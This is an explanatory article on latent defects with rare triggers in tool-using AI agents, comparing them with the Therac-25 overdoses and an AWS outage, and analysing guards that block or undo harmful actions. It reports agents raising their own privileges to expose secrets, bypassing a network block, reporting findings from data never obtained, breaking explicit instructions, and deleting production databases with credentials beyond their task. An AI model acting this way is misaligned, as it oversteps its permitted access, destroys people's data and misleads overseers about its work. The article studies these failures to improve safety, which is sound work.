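# Latent defects with rare triggers in tool-using AI agents, and the guards meant to catch them

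## What is a latent defect with a rare trigger, and what is a guard?

A latent defect is a flaw that has no visible effect until a particular condition, its trigger, occurs. Engineers have studied such flaws in ordinary software for decades. They matter for AI agents because agents act on files, databases and cloud accounts, so a flaw that stayed hidden through thousands of harmless runs can destroy a company's data. Guards are the mechanisms that engineers put around an agent to stop or undo harmful actions.

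An agent is a language model that works in a loop: it chooses an action, calls a tool, reads the result and chooses again. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) argue that coding agents are risky mainly because they now execute changes instead of just suggesting them, so a mistake can alter code or infrastructure before anyone has looked at it. They examined 16,586 problem reports that users of AI coding tools had filed on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and confirmed 547 safety failures in ordinary, non-malicious work. In 134 of these, the agent destroyed data, code or system files. The counts show what such failures look like but not how often they occur per task, because people file reports when something has gone wrong.

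### One task, step by step

Suppose a company rents machines and databases from a cloud provider. Its engineers create some for tests and forget about them. Later, an engineer asks an agent to delete the temporary resources.

The harness, the ordinary software around the model, sends the model this request and a list of available tools. The model outputs a tool call, a structured request that makes a program read or change something outside the model. This first call requests a list of every resource labeled "temporary". The harness checks that its permissions allow the call, runs it with the company's credential (the digital key that the cloud provider accepts) and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then calls a second tool to read a file listing resources that nobody may delete. The model compares the two lists and issues a delete call for each temporary resource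 that is not protected. When there are none left to delete, it writes a short report and the loop ends.

The effect of a delete call depends on the system state, which includes facts that don't appear in the call: who is using the machine, how old the label is, what the credential gives access to, and whether the file of protected resources is where it should be. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's run as a chain in which each action turns one state into the next, where a state covers both the agent and its environment. The same call can be correct in one state and do serious damage in another, and the agent knows only the part of the state that its tools have reported.

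### Defect, trigger and failure

Now suppose that the tool that reads the protected list has a defect and returns an empty list when it cannot find the file. The defect does no harm for months, because the file is always there. Then a colleague moves the file to another folder, which is the trigger. The next morning the tool returns an empty list, as if nothing needed protection. The failure occurs when the agent deletes a production database that began as a test and is still labeled "temporary".

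*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between a fault (the defect), an error (the part of the system's state that is wrong) and a failure (when the service itself goes wrong). A fault is dormant until something activates it, and many errors never become failures. In the example, the error is the empty list. If no production database had been mislabeled that morning, nobody would have noticed the empty list, and the defect would have remained in place.

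A trigger is also different from a symptom. Chillarege and Bassin (1995), in *Software Triggers as a Function of Time*, studied two years of customer failures in an IBM operating system of several million lines. They describe a trigger as the condition that activates a fault, and a symptom as a sign that something has happened, such as a crash or an error message. Triggers and symptoms have a many-to-many relationship. They observed that faults often lay dormant throughout development and then for several years of customer use, and that different classes of trigger peaked at different times after release, so a first few months without failures is weak evidence that a system is sound.

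In the cloud example, the defect is in a tool. Al Hasan and Biswas record a similar real case, in which an agent's file-writing tool stripped bytes from characters outside the basic English set. Such a tool would handle plain English text correctly but damage the first file that contained an accented name.

The defect can also lie in the model's judgment. Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Meltdowns*, asked an agent to summarise a file that it had no permission to read. The agent searched the machine, learned from a system log that it could obtain administrator rights, and used them to print the machine's environment settings, which exposed the protected secret and the researchers' OpenAI key. Every program involved worked as designed. The flaw was in what the model treated as a reasonable next step, although a stricter configuration would have made that step ineffective. Avižienis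 and colleagues note that system failures often turn out to result from several coexisting faults.

Harnesses also introduce defects. In a small trial with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Jha and colleagues saw an agent meet a network block, stop, and write down what it had found. The harness was in a mode that keeps the agent working until it reaches its goal, so it prompted the agent to continue. The agent then bypassed the block to look for a dataset that had never existed. Behaviour also differed between harnesses running the same model. Among four harnesses running OpenAI's GPT-5, one produced 94 of the 110 false claims about results, and another produced 30 of the 66 cases in which the agent raised its own privileges.

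It is harder to distinguish a configuration defect from a mismatch between parts that are each acceptable alone. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that models being tested for hacking skill had reached real systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* quotes the company's later explanation that Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, while a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traces the connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. The instruction suited the closed environment Anthropic intended, and a live connection might have suited some other test. Together, the instruction and the connection led one model to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python code, and another to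 attack a real company's website in four separate runs. The defect has the same form as one in office work, although the assigned task here was itself an attack.

### Kinds of trigger

Triggers fall into overlapping groups according to what is wrong with the state. State can be missing, as with the file that a colleague moved. Jha and colleagues tested several such conditions, including a missing file, a missing software package and a web page that returns "not found".

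State can also be stale. Al Hasan and Biswas describe an agent that relied on an eight-day-old document and tried to overwrite a working production environment with redundant code. Nothing in an old document marks it as out of date, so the agent gets no error message. Misleading state is worse in this respect, because the system actively gives a false signal. In one run by Jha and colleagues, the address of a data file returned an error, but a Google cache page returned a success code with ordinary web-page text. The agent parsed the page as a table, saved the result and reported findings from data it had never obtained.

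Unusual timing can make a sequence of correct steps harmful. For example, an agent lists the idle machines, a colleague starts a job on one of them, and half a minute later the agent deletes that machine, relying on a list that was accurate when the tool produced it. Software engineers call this a race condition, and one contributed to the radiation overdoses from the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s. How long a step lasts can also matter. Wang and colleagues give the example of a household robot that puts water on to boil, then leaves the kitchen to fetch a parcel. Each action is harmless, but the danger grows the longer the stove is unattended.

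The last group consists of rare combinations of ordinary conditions. If a mislabelled database, a moved file and an absent owner each occur independently in one task in twenty, all three occur together in one task in 8,000. Avižienis and colleagues hold that most faults left in large, complex software are of this type, activated by intricate combinations of internal state and outside requests. *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type* (Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff, 2016) reports support for this idea, since bugs that testers cannot reliably reproduce tended to need more interacting factors to cause a failure. Chillarege and Bassin's list of triggers includes recovery from an earlier error, restart, heavy load and unusual configurations, all of which any system encounters sooner or later.

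Someone can also plant a trigger on purpose. Avižienis and colleagues count logic bombs and trapdoors among malicious faults. A model with a backdoor, like one with an accidental latent defect, behaves harmlessly until some condition holds. But a person chose the backdoor's condition and may have hidden it, so it need not resemble anything that honest use would produce.

### Two sources of rarity

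A failure can be rare because its trigger seldom occurs, or because the model seldom picks the harmful action in a state that arises every day. In a log, both look like one bad run among many thousands.

Experiments by Jha and colleagues show how common unsafe behaviour can be once the unusual state is present. Of 2,000 runs with simulated faults, 1,297 (64.9 percent) contained at least one unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity. The same grading flagged one behaviour of that severity in 406 successful runs without faults, or about 0.25 percent. The ratio between these figures is rough, because "unsafe" ranges from intrusive searches of a stranger's website to changes in access rights, and the fault-free sample contains only runs that succeeded. Still, it is hard to dispute that unsafe behaviour was more common in the runs with faults.

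Rarity of choice arises because language models normally draw each next piece of text at random from a probability distribution, so one input can lead to different actions on different occasions. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five chat models, 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when it always took the most likely next piece. When it drew at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 percent of them. The requests were harmful and the models had no tools, so the percentages are weak evidence about agents doing legitimate work, but agents draw their actions from the same sort of distribution. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025)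 points out that a model can answer safely throughout a small trial and still produce dangerous output once it handles billions of requests.

An average over everyday use can differ greatly from the rate in one chosen situation. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's safety document for its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model tried to get round a restriction in under 0.01 percent of monitored outputs. In coding tests that started from a prepared situation, it behaved destructively in 18 to 25 percent of cases. These are different behaviours, so the ratio of the two figures is meaningless, but the gap is large enough to make the everyday average a poor guide to what happens in a particular situation.

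Inconsistency is a different and far more visible problem, in which an agent often fails a task that it can also solve. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task and found low consistency throughout. Their score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Five runs are usually enough to reveal that an agent fails half the time. An agent that fails once in 10,000 runs would have a true score of 0.9996, and five runs would almost certainly miss the failure. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) treats consistency across repeated runs and tolerance of infrastructure faults as separate properties, since an agent may have one without the other.

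Fault tests can miss the problem too if they count only finished tasks. Rabanser and colleagues injected faults with a probability of 0.2, and most models still completed nearly as many tasks as before. Jha and colleagues examined what agents did during their tasks and found unsafe behaviour there.

### Guards and the probability of harm

A guard is any mechanism outside the agent's own reasoning that can block, delay, limit or reverse its actions. In the cloud example, the harness could compare every delete call with the protected list and reject those that match. A guard that applies fixed rules like this before a call runs is a gate. A second language model that reads the proposed call and gives a verdict is a judge. A credential that reaches only the test account limits the damage any call can do, and a provider that keeps deleted databases for thirty days makes the deletion reversible.

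An instruction that forbids the agent to touch production is not a guard, because it works only if the model follows it. Al Hasan and Biswas found that agents had broken an explicit constraint or instruction in 221 of the 547 incidents, more than in any other category. In one, a developer had told the agent to add code without modifying anything that already existed, but the agent changed a configuration file and the system failed to start.

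A guard's miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through. Avižienis and colleagues use its complement, coverage, the probability that a protection works given that the error it should handle has occurred, so a coverage of 0.9 means a miss rate of 0.1.

The probability that a task ends in harm is then a sum over all the states in which the agent might find itself:

P(harm per task) = Σ P(state) × P(harmful action | state) × P(all guards miss | state, action)

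The vertical bar means "given". Suppose a single state occurs in 1 task in 10,000, the agent chooses a harmful action in a fifth of those cases, and the guards miss a tenth of those actions. The product is 0.0001 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 in a million. At a million tasks a day, 100 tasks reach the state, 20 lead to a harmful attempt, the guards stop 18, and 2 get through.

A very different system can produce the same total. If the state occurs in half of all tasks and the agent picks the harmful action in 1 case in 25,000, the same guards still let through 2 harmful actions a day. But the two systems need different tests. A tester who creates the rare state on purpose and runs the agent ten times has an 89 percent chance of seeing the harmful action at least once. The common state needs no setup, but the tester should expect to need about 25,000 runs to see the harmful action. The formula also doesn't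 account for how bad each harm is. Rabanser and colleagues multiply the probability of a violation by its expected severity, and they keep the result out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare catastrophes.

The last factor, the miss rate, is the easiest to get wrong because engineers usually measure it in ordinary conditions, whereas the formula requires the rate in the state that caused the harmful action. Two guards that each miss a tenth of harmful actions miss a hundredth together only if their misses are independent. In the cloud example, the gate reads the same protected list as the agent's tool. When that file disappears, both treat everything as unprotected, so the gate blocks nothing. The miss rate rises from 0.1 to 1, and the result rises from two harmful actions a day to twenty.

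Anthropic's hacking tests also combined exposure with missing guards, though by design rather than through a shared file. Anthropic reported that the models in the affected evaluations ran without the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses against misuse. The models still had their safety training, but that training acts through the model's own choices, so it is not a guard in the sense used here.

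## What did earlier automated systems show about such defects?

Flaws with rare triggers caused deaths and large outages in ordinary automation well before anyone built agents. Two cases are documented well enough to follow step by step: the Therac-25 radiation overdoses in the 1980s and the failure of an Amazon database service in October 2025.

### A radiotherapy machine that relied on software

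Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with electrons or X-rays. Eleven went into use in the United States and Canada, and between June 1985 and January 1987 they gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. They had to infer much about how AECL developed the software, but their account of the best-known fault follows AECL's description to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

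The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by AECL, could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. In electron mode, magnets spread a fairly weak beam before it reached the patient. X-ray mode needed about 100 times as much beam current, because the beam first struck a target that converted it into X-rays, and a filter then absorbed much of the output. A rotating turntable moved the equipment for each mode into the beam's path. If the turntable was in the wrong position when the strong beam came on, the beam reached the patient without passing through the target or filter. Manufacturers had traditionally guarded against this with interlocks, physical devices that prevent the beam from starting when the equipment is out of place. AECL replaced many of these with software checks on the Therac-25.

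### The eight-second fault at Tyler

In March 1986, an experienced operator at a cancer center in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed return through the remaining fields, saw "beam ready" and turned the beam on. The patient, who died five months later, had been prescribed 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that he received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second, on a spot about a centimeter across.

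Several routines in the program ran at the same time and exchanged information through shared variables. Leveson and Turner describe a sequence that runs roughly as follows:

1. The operator enters X-ray mode and moves down to the command line at the bottom of the screen. The keyboard routine stores the mode and sets a flag meaning that data entry is complete.
2. The set-up routine reads the mode, loads the beam settings for X-rays and begins to set a group of magnets, which takes about eight seconds.
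3. The operator moves the cursor up, changes the mode to electron and returns to the command line before the eight seconds are over. The screen now shows electron mode.
4. A separate routine reads the new mode and moves the turntable to the electron position.
5. The set-up routine looks for edits during its first short wait for the magnets, but a programming error stops it from looking during the later waits. It misses the change.
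6. When the magnets are ready, the set-up routine finds the "complete" flag, hands over to the next phase and never reads the mode again.

The beam was then set for X-rays while the turntable was positioned for electrons, and no part of the program compared the two. The flag was also misleading, since it recorded only that the cursor had reached the command line at some point, not whether it was still there.

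AECL sent engineers the next day. They tested the machine for a day and never saw "Malfunction 54", the message that had appeared during the treatment. One of them reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. They suggested an electrical fault, but an outside firm found none, and the center resumed treatments on April 7. Four days later the same operator made the same correction with another patient, who died within three weeks.

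This time she remembered exactly what she had done. Leveson and Turner report that she and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, eventually made the message appear again and discovered that the fault depended on the speed of editing. Hager had to practice before he could type fast enough to produce the fault at will. An AECL engineer who tried the next day failed until Hager told him to type faster.

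The time between keystrokes was part of the machine's state, but nobody had recorded it, so the engineers had probably performed the right steps at the wrong speed. The trigger also became more likely as the operator got faster at the keyboard. The machine had treated more than 500 patients at Tyler over two years before the first accident there. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then clarified that he meant hours of use. Edward Miller, an FDA official, concluded that testing was unlikely to find every error that depends on an operator acting within a very narrow period.

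### The counter at Yakima

The overdose of January 1987 in Yakima, Washington, came from a different flaw. An operator had moved the turntable to a third position, in which a lamp and a mirror show where the beam will fall. The beam should never come on while the turntable is in that position. The operator then gave the "set" command, which should have returned the turntable to its treatment position, and started the beam. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. He already had terminal cancer, and died in April from complications related to the overdose.

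Leveson and Turner trace the fault to a variable called Class3. While the machine waited for the operator to finish setting up, one routine ran several hundred times, adding 1 to Class3 each time. A second routine checked the turntable's position only if Class3 was not zero. Class3 had only 8 bits, so it could not hold a number above 255, and it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The overdose occurred because the operator gave the "set" command just as Class3 returned to zero.

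If such commands arrive at random points in the count, about 1 in 256 coincides with a skipped check, and a tester needs about 177 attempts to have a 50% chance of hitting one. When AECL's engineers tested the machine, it appeared to work perfectly, and they could not reproduce the overdose. They found the flaw only when they examined the software. The repair was a simple change that made the routine set Class3 to a fixed value instead of adding to it.

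AECL had already designed changes in response to the Tyler accidents but had not yet installed them. They included a hardware circuit that would shut off the beam after one excessive pulse. One of AECL's managers said the changes would also have prevented the Yakima overdose. The company made this claim after the accident, but it is plausible because a circuit that reacts to the radiation itself does not depend on which software error caused the overdose.

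### The same error in the Therac-20

An older model, the Therac-20, shared some of the code. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy center in Chicago, looked for the same fault in his center's Therac-20 and at first could not find it. He had noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began to use the machine, sometimes three times a week, and then not again for months. The students made unusual mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger found that the blown fuses were associated with certain editing sequences, and that the fault behind the Tyler accidents was causing them.

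Nobody was hurt, because the Therac-20 had independent circuits that monitored the scanning of the beam and kept it from turning on. The two machines differed in other ways, so this is not a controlled experiment, but the blown fuses show that the protection worked. The dangerous state arose on both machines, and the software mishandled it on both. The large difference was in the chance that every guard misses, which is the last factor in the formula given earlier for the probability of harm.

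The interlocks also concealed the defect. The fuses had been blowing ever since the center acquired the machine, but nobody had connected this with the software. AECL's engineers had reused routines from the Therac-20 in the new model, apparently without the quality assurance manager's knowledge. People could easily mistake years of use without injury for evidence that the code was sound, but the hardware was partly responsible for that record. Leveson and Turner warn against assuming that software is safe because people have used it extensively elsewhere.

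Leveson (1995), in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book *Safeware*, describes the Therac-25's software as highly reliable, since it worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. In her view, AECL mistook that reliability for safety. A component is reliable if it does its job consistently, but safety is about whether the whole system causes harm, which depends on what surrounds the component when it goes wrong. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, writes that software by itself is neither safe nor unsafe, and that the flaws that killed people on one machine were not dangerous on the other.

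Leveson gives two reasons not to rely on software reliability in place of an interlock. The first is that complex software will always contain another error, so nobody can count on it never failing. The second is that most software accidents, she argues, come from flawed requirements, where a program does exactly what its designers specified in a situation they did not foresee. The Therac-25 accidents were unusual in that coding errors played a large part.

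### Estimates and warnings

AECL had assessed the machine's hazards in March 1983 with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the events that could cause it and combines their probabilities. The analysis excluded programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them, and treated computer errors as the result of faulty hardware or random disturbances. It gave "computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, or one error in 100 billion treatments if the figure is per treatment, and "computer selects wrong mode" 4 × 10⁻⁹. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number.

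A later estimate did more direct harm by misleading hospital staff about the cause of an injury. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL suspected a faulty switch, redesigned the mechanism and told hospitals that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. AECL had never reproduced the switch failure, and Leveson and Turner think a software error was the more probable cause. In December, more than a year before the accident with the counter, a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn. The hospital's physicist later wrote that, given such an improvement in safety, the staff had not believed the machine could be at fault. They X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes.

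Leveson goes further and rejects probabilities for specific software flaws, because engineers who knew enough about a flaw to estimate its probability would know enough to fix it. She writes that in every software accident she had studied over 30 years, someone had used a probabilistic assessment to argue that the accident could not happen. Her cases are all accidents, so they cannot show how often such assessments are right, but they are good evidence that a very low estimated probability offers no reassurance if the calculation omits the actual cause.

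The machine also gave its operators false dose readings. The ion chambers that measured the dose read low when the concentrated beam overloaded them. During the first Tyler accident, the display showed 6 units delivered out of 202. At Hamilton it showed "no dose", so the operator tried again four times, and the patient received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads. If an instrument is accurate at normal doses but reads low in an overdose, checks at normal doses will not reveal the fault.

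A low reading could lead the operator to give more radiation. After a fault it classed as minor, the machine paused, and the operator could resume treatment by pressing one key, up to five times in a row. Many error messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number, and the operator's manual did not explain them. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to the messages and that her training had convinced her an overdose was virtually impossible. During the first Tyler accident, she could neither see nor hear the patient because the video monitor was off and the audio monitor was broken.

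In November 1985 Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions stop the treatment completely. AECL instead reduced the number of permitted restarts from five to three. *Therac-25 Accidents* (2024), a medical physicist's account, lists the lack of a permanent shutdown among the causes of two deaths. The regulator and a consultant for the Hamilton clinic had also requested an independent sensor for the turntable's position. AECL did not announce one until February 1987, after four more overdoses. The FDA had concluded that software alone could not assure safe operation, and that month it asked AECL to recommend that clinics stop routine treatments. The final plan, in July, combined software repairs with hardware that could stop the beam on its own.

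### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

Late on October 19, 2025, customers lost access to DynamoDB, a database service that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs in Northern Virginia. The effects spread widely, and heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that they crippled the messaging service Signal for hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) attributes the outage to a latent race condition in the software that maintained DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the directory that translates internet names into numerical addresses.

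Two kinds of program shared this work. The Planner regularly wrote a new plan listing the machines that should receive traffic for each of the service's names. The Enactor copied the plan into DNS, one name at a time. AWS ran three independent copies of the Enactor in separate locations so the system could survive losing one. Each Enactor checked once, before it started copying, that its plan was newer than the last one applied. Copying normally took little time, so the result of this check was still valid when the Enactor finished.

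That night one Enactor was unusually delayed and had to retry several names. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans. A second Enactor took the newest, applied it quickly to every name and started a clean-up that deletes plans many generations old. At the same time the delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional name and replaced the new plan with its own old one. Its check should have prevented this, but the result was out of date by then. The clean-up then deleted the old plan because of its age, although it was now live, which removed every address for that name at once.

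The deletion also left every Enactor unable to apply another plan, so engineers had to repair the system. AWS does not say how long the defect had been dormant. Retrying after a delay, checking a plan's age and deleting old plans are all sensible steps, but the order in which they happened caused the harm. Redundancy also contributed, because a single Enactor would have had no faster copy to overtake it.

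Engineers identified the DNS problem in 50 minutes and restored the records at 2:25 a.m., but other services did not fully recover until that afternoon. The system that rents out virtual machines holds a temporary lease on each physical server, and many leases expired during the outage. So many needed renewal at once that the attempts timed out and rejoined the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this state. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system until the queue cleared.

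Some protective mechanisms made the outage worse. Healthy machines that had not yet received their network settings failed the health checks used to remove broken machines from service. Automatic failover then removed working capacity until engineers disabled the failover. AWS had also designed its customer support site to bypass an account-data system if that system failed to respond successfully. During the outage, the system returned invalid answers that did not trigger the bypass, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

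AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and said that, before turning them back on, it would fix the race condition and add protections against incorrect plans. It also planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer, which spreads traffic across machines, can remove when health checks fail. Such a limit reduces the damage even when nobody has foreseen the cause.

### What carries over to agents

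Agents depend on the same kinds of software. The agent in the earlier example, which deletes a machine based on an outdated list, makes the same mistake as the delayed Enactor. Agents may also trigger timing faults that people seldom do. At Tyler, an operator needed practice to complete the edit in eight seconds, but a program that issues tool calls can easily act faster. A system that people have used for years without trouble may never have been used at that speed.

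The main difference is that the earlier programs were deterministic. They always did the same thing in the same state, including the timing of every event. Once Hager knew the sequence and the speed, he could produce the malfunction whenever he wanted, and repeating the sequence could show whether a repair had removed it. An agent's harness and tools are usually deterministic too, but its model may produce different outputs in identical states.

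AECL's engineers missed the Tyler fault because they had not recreated the state that triggered it, but an agent can behave harmlessly even in the right state. If a model takes the harmful action one time in five, as in the earlier calculation, an engineer who reconstructs the state perfectly and runs the agent once has an 80 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Ten runs will probably reveal the action, but confirming a repair is harder. If a change to the model only reduces the rate to one in fifty, there is still about an 82 percent chance that ten more runs will all look clean.

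This also weakens one of Leveson's arguments against probabilities. In ordinary software, an engineer who understands a flaw well enough to estimate its effects can usually remove it. But an engineer can measure how often a language model misbehaves in a given state without knowing what inside the model causes it. Her objection still applies to estimates of how often the state will occur, because the dangerous state may be one nobody thought to include.

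The Therac-20's protection is also harder to copy in an agent. Its circuits monitored a physical process whose unsafe condition could be measured. Whether an agent's tool call does harm often depends on the state of the system, so a guard needs information about that state as well as the command.

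## How does an unusual system state lead an agent to a harmful action?

On February 26, 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, which runs free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. The founder, Alexey Grigorev, described the events in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026) and in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. The trouble began with a missing file, but the agent deleted the database after the file had been restored.

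### What a Terraform state file does

Terraform is a program that creates and deletes cloud resources such as databases, networks and servers. An engineer writes configuration files describing the resources a system should have. Terraform keeps a separate state file that links each item in the configuration to the real resource it created for that item.

Three Terraform commands depend on the state file. `terraform plan` compares the configuration with the resources recorded in the file and lists the changes needed to make them match. `terraform apply` makes those changes. `terraform destroy` deletes every resource recorded in the file. None of these commands searches the cloud account for resources missing from the file. If the file itself is missing, Terraform plans to create the whole system, even if it is already running.

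The effect of "terraform destroy" depends almost entirely on which state file is in the folder. The same command deletes nothing if the file is empty, but deletes a company's production system if the file is the one for that system.

By default, Terraform keeps its state file on the computer where it runs. Grigorev had just moved to a new computer, and his state file was still on the old one, though he thought it was in S3, Amazon's online storage service.

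### From a new laptop to a deleted database

Grigorev wanted to move a second project's website to AWS, where the course platform already ran. His agent, Claude Code, advised him to keep the two projects separate. He added the new site to the existing Terraform configuration anyway, because sharing a private network would save him perhaps $5 to $10 a month. As a result, one state file would cover both the new site and the course platform. He also ran the agent in a mode that skips permission requests.

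Grigorev did not publish a full transcript, so the middle column below infers the agent's assumptions from the messages and actions he reports.

| What happened | What the agent seems to have assumed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| At about 10 p.m. the agent ran "plan" and went straight on to "apply". | Nothing existed yet, so Terraform had to create about a hundred resources. | The course platform was running. Its state file was on the old computer. |
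| Grigorev stopped the agent, which had already created some resources. He told it to find the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. | It could tell the duplicates from the production resources. | This was probably correct. Grigorev reports no damage from this stage. |
| Grigorev copied his old Terraform folder to the laptop as an archive and pointed the agent to it. The agent unpacked it. | The archive's contents belonged in the working folder. | He meant the archive only for comparison and thought the cleanup was over. Unpacking it replaced the new state file with the one for production. |
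| The agent reported that it could not finish the deletions one by one and proposed "terraform destroy". | The state file listed the duplicates. | The state file listed the course platform. |
| The command finished at about 11 p.m. | The cleanup was complete. | The platform's database, network, servers and load balancers were gone, and so were the automatic backups. |

AWS staff found a copy of the last backup that Grigorev could not see in his account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table in the recovered database held 1,943,200 rows of student answers. Grigorev writes that without that copy, the data from older courses would have been lost permanently.

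The missing file by itself caused only unwanted duplicates. The file that replaced it was the right one for the course platform, and if the agent had run "plan" again, Terraform would have recognized the platform. But the agent was still carrying out a cleanup it had begun before the file arrived. It said it was using "destroy" because Terraform had created the duplicates and was therefore the cleanest way to remove them. That reasoning would have been sound an hour earlier. The delayed program in the DynamoDB outage similarly relied on a check that had gone out of date.

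Replacing the state file may have reversed the effect of the command. The newer file held Terraform's only record of the duplicates, so if the older file overwrote it completely, "destroy" could no longer delete any remaining duplicates and could only delete production.

Grigorev stopped the agent's first action because he expected five or six new resources and saw about a hundred. He let the second go ahead because the agent's explanation made sense to him. He knew what the archive contained but had not noticed where the agent unpacked it, and the agent's proposal did not account for what the unpacking had changed. Terraform normally lists what it is about to destroy and waits for someone to type "yes", but according to Grigorev's timeline, the deletion came from an "auto-approve" command, which skips the wait.

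### Where was the defect?

Every program involved worked as designed. Terraform planned a new system because it had no record of an old one, and later deleted what was on record. AWS deleted the backups along with the database, as its service normally does, which Grigorev says he hadn't known.

The location of the state file best fits the definition of a latent defect. It did no harm as long as Grigorev used one computer, and the new laptop was the trigger. However, this defect explains the duplicates better than the deletion. The deletion also required several other conditions: a single state file for everything, an agent that ran without permission checks, backups that disappeared with the database, and an archive that arrived in the middle of a cleanup. Changing any one of these would have prevented the loss or made it much smaller.

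It is less clear how much of the fault lay in the agent's judgment. Grigorev doesn't blame Claude, since he saw the command coming and agreed to it. But he also says that, working by hand, he would never have unpacked his production state into the working folder and then run "destroy", because he knows exactly what that does. In the interview he recalls telling the agent not to touch production and to show him a list before deleting anything. His earlier account gives a milder instruction, to delete only the duplicates. In either version, the agent went from deleting particular resources to deleting everything in a file without first checking its contents. Terraform has a command that lists those contents in seconds, so it is fair to count the failure to check as a defect too.

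### A credential with more reach than anyone knew

Two months later, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026) that the agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system that engineers use for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch.

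Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database, at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. It searched for a credential that would allow the deletion and found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent a single request, which deleted the production volume, and apparently its backups, within nine seconds.

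PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane did not know that it could also delete volumes, and he complains that nobody can restrict a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. Railway disputes part of this in its reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (2026). It lists tokens limited to one workspace or project, but admits that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. Both sides agree that this token had access to everything in the account. Crane is also largely right about operations, because workspace and project tokens are limited in where they work but not restricted to a task such as changing domains.

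The agent's use of an older programming interface also mattered, because that interface deleted the volume immediately. When a person deletes a volume through Railway's website, the company waits 48 hours before removing the data, so someone who knew only the website could reasonably have thought that such a deletion was easy to undo. Railway has since added the delay to the older interface.

Accounts of the incident differ mainly because they were written on different days. Crane's post and the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harm involving AI, both date the deletion to Friday, April 24, 2026. Crane wrote more than 30 hours later, when PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup and he was helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Someone who read only his post would conclude that three months of data were gone.

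On April 27 Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. He explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Railway is the main source for the claim that nothing was missing, but Crane confirmed the recovery himself, so any permanent loss was probably small. The customers still had about three days of disruption.

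The two accidents had different kinds of triggers. At DataTalks.Club, the agent worked from a file that had changed during the task. At PocketOS, the mismatch was an everyday engineering error that became dangerous because the agent could access a much more powerful credential.

### What an agent's "confession" is worth

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not read Railway's documentation, and had broken a rule against destructive commands. Crane presents this reply as the agent's admission on the record, and his post takes its title from it.

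An agent's later explanation of its action is weak evidence of the cause. When a user asks a language model to explain an earlier action, the model generates new text from whatever is in the conversation, which in this case probably included the safety rules, the commands it had run and a question from an angry customer. The model can accurately list the rules it broke from that material, whether or not those rules affected the original choice. *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), a Russian news report, reports that Anthropic has warned, in connection with its own models, that nobody can reliably establish a model's motives from its own explanations alone.

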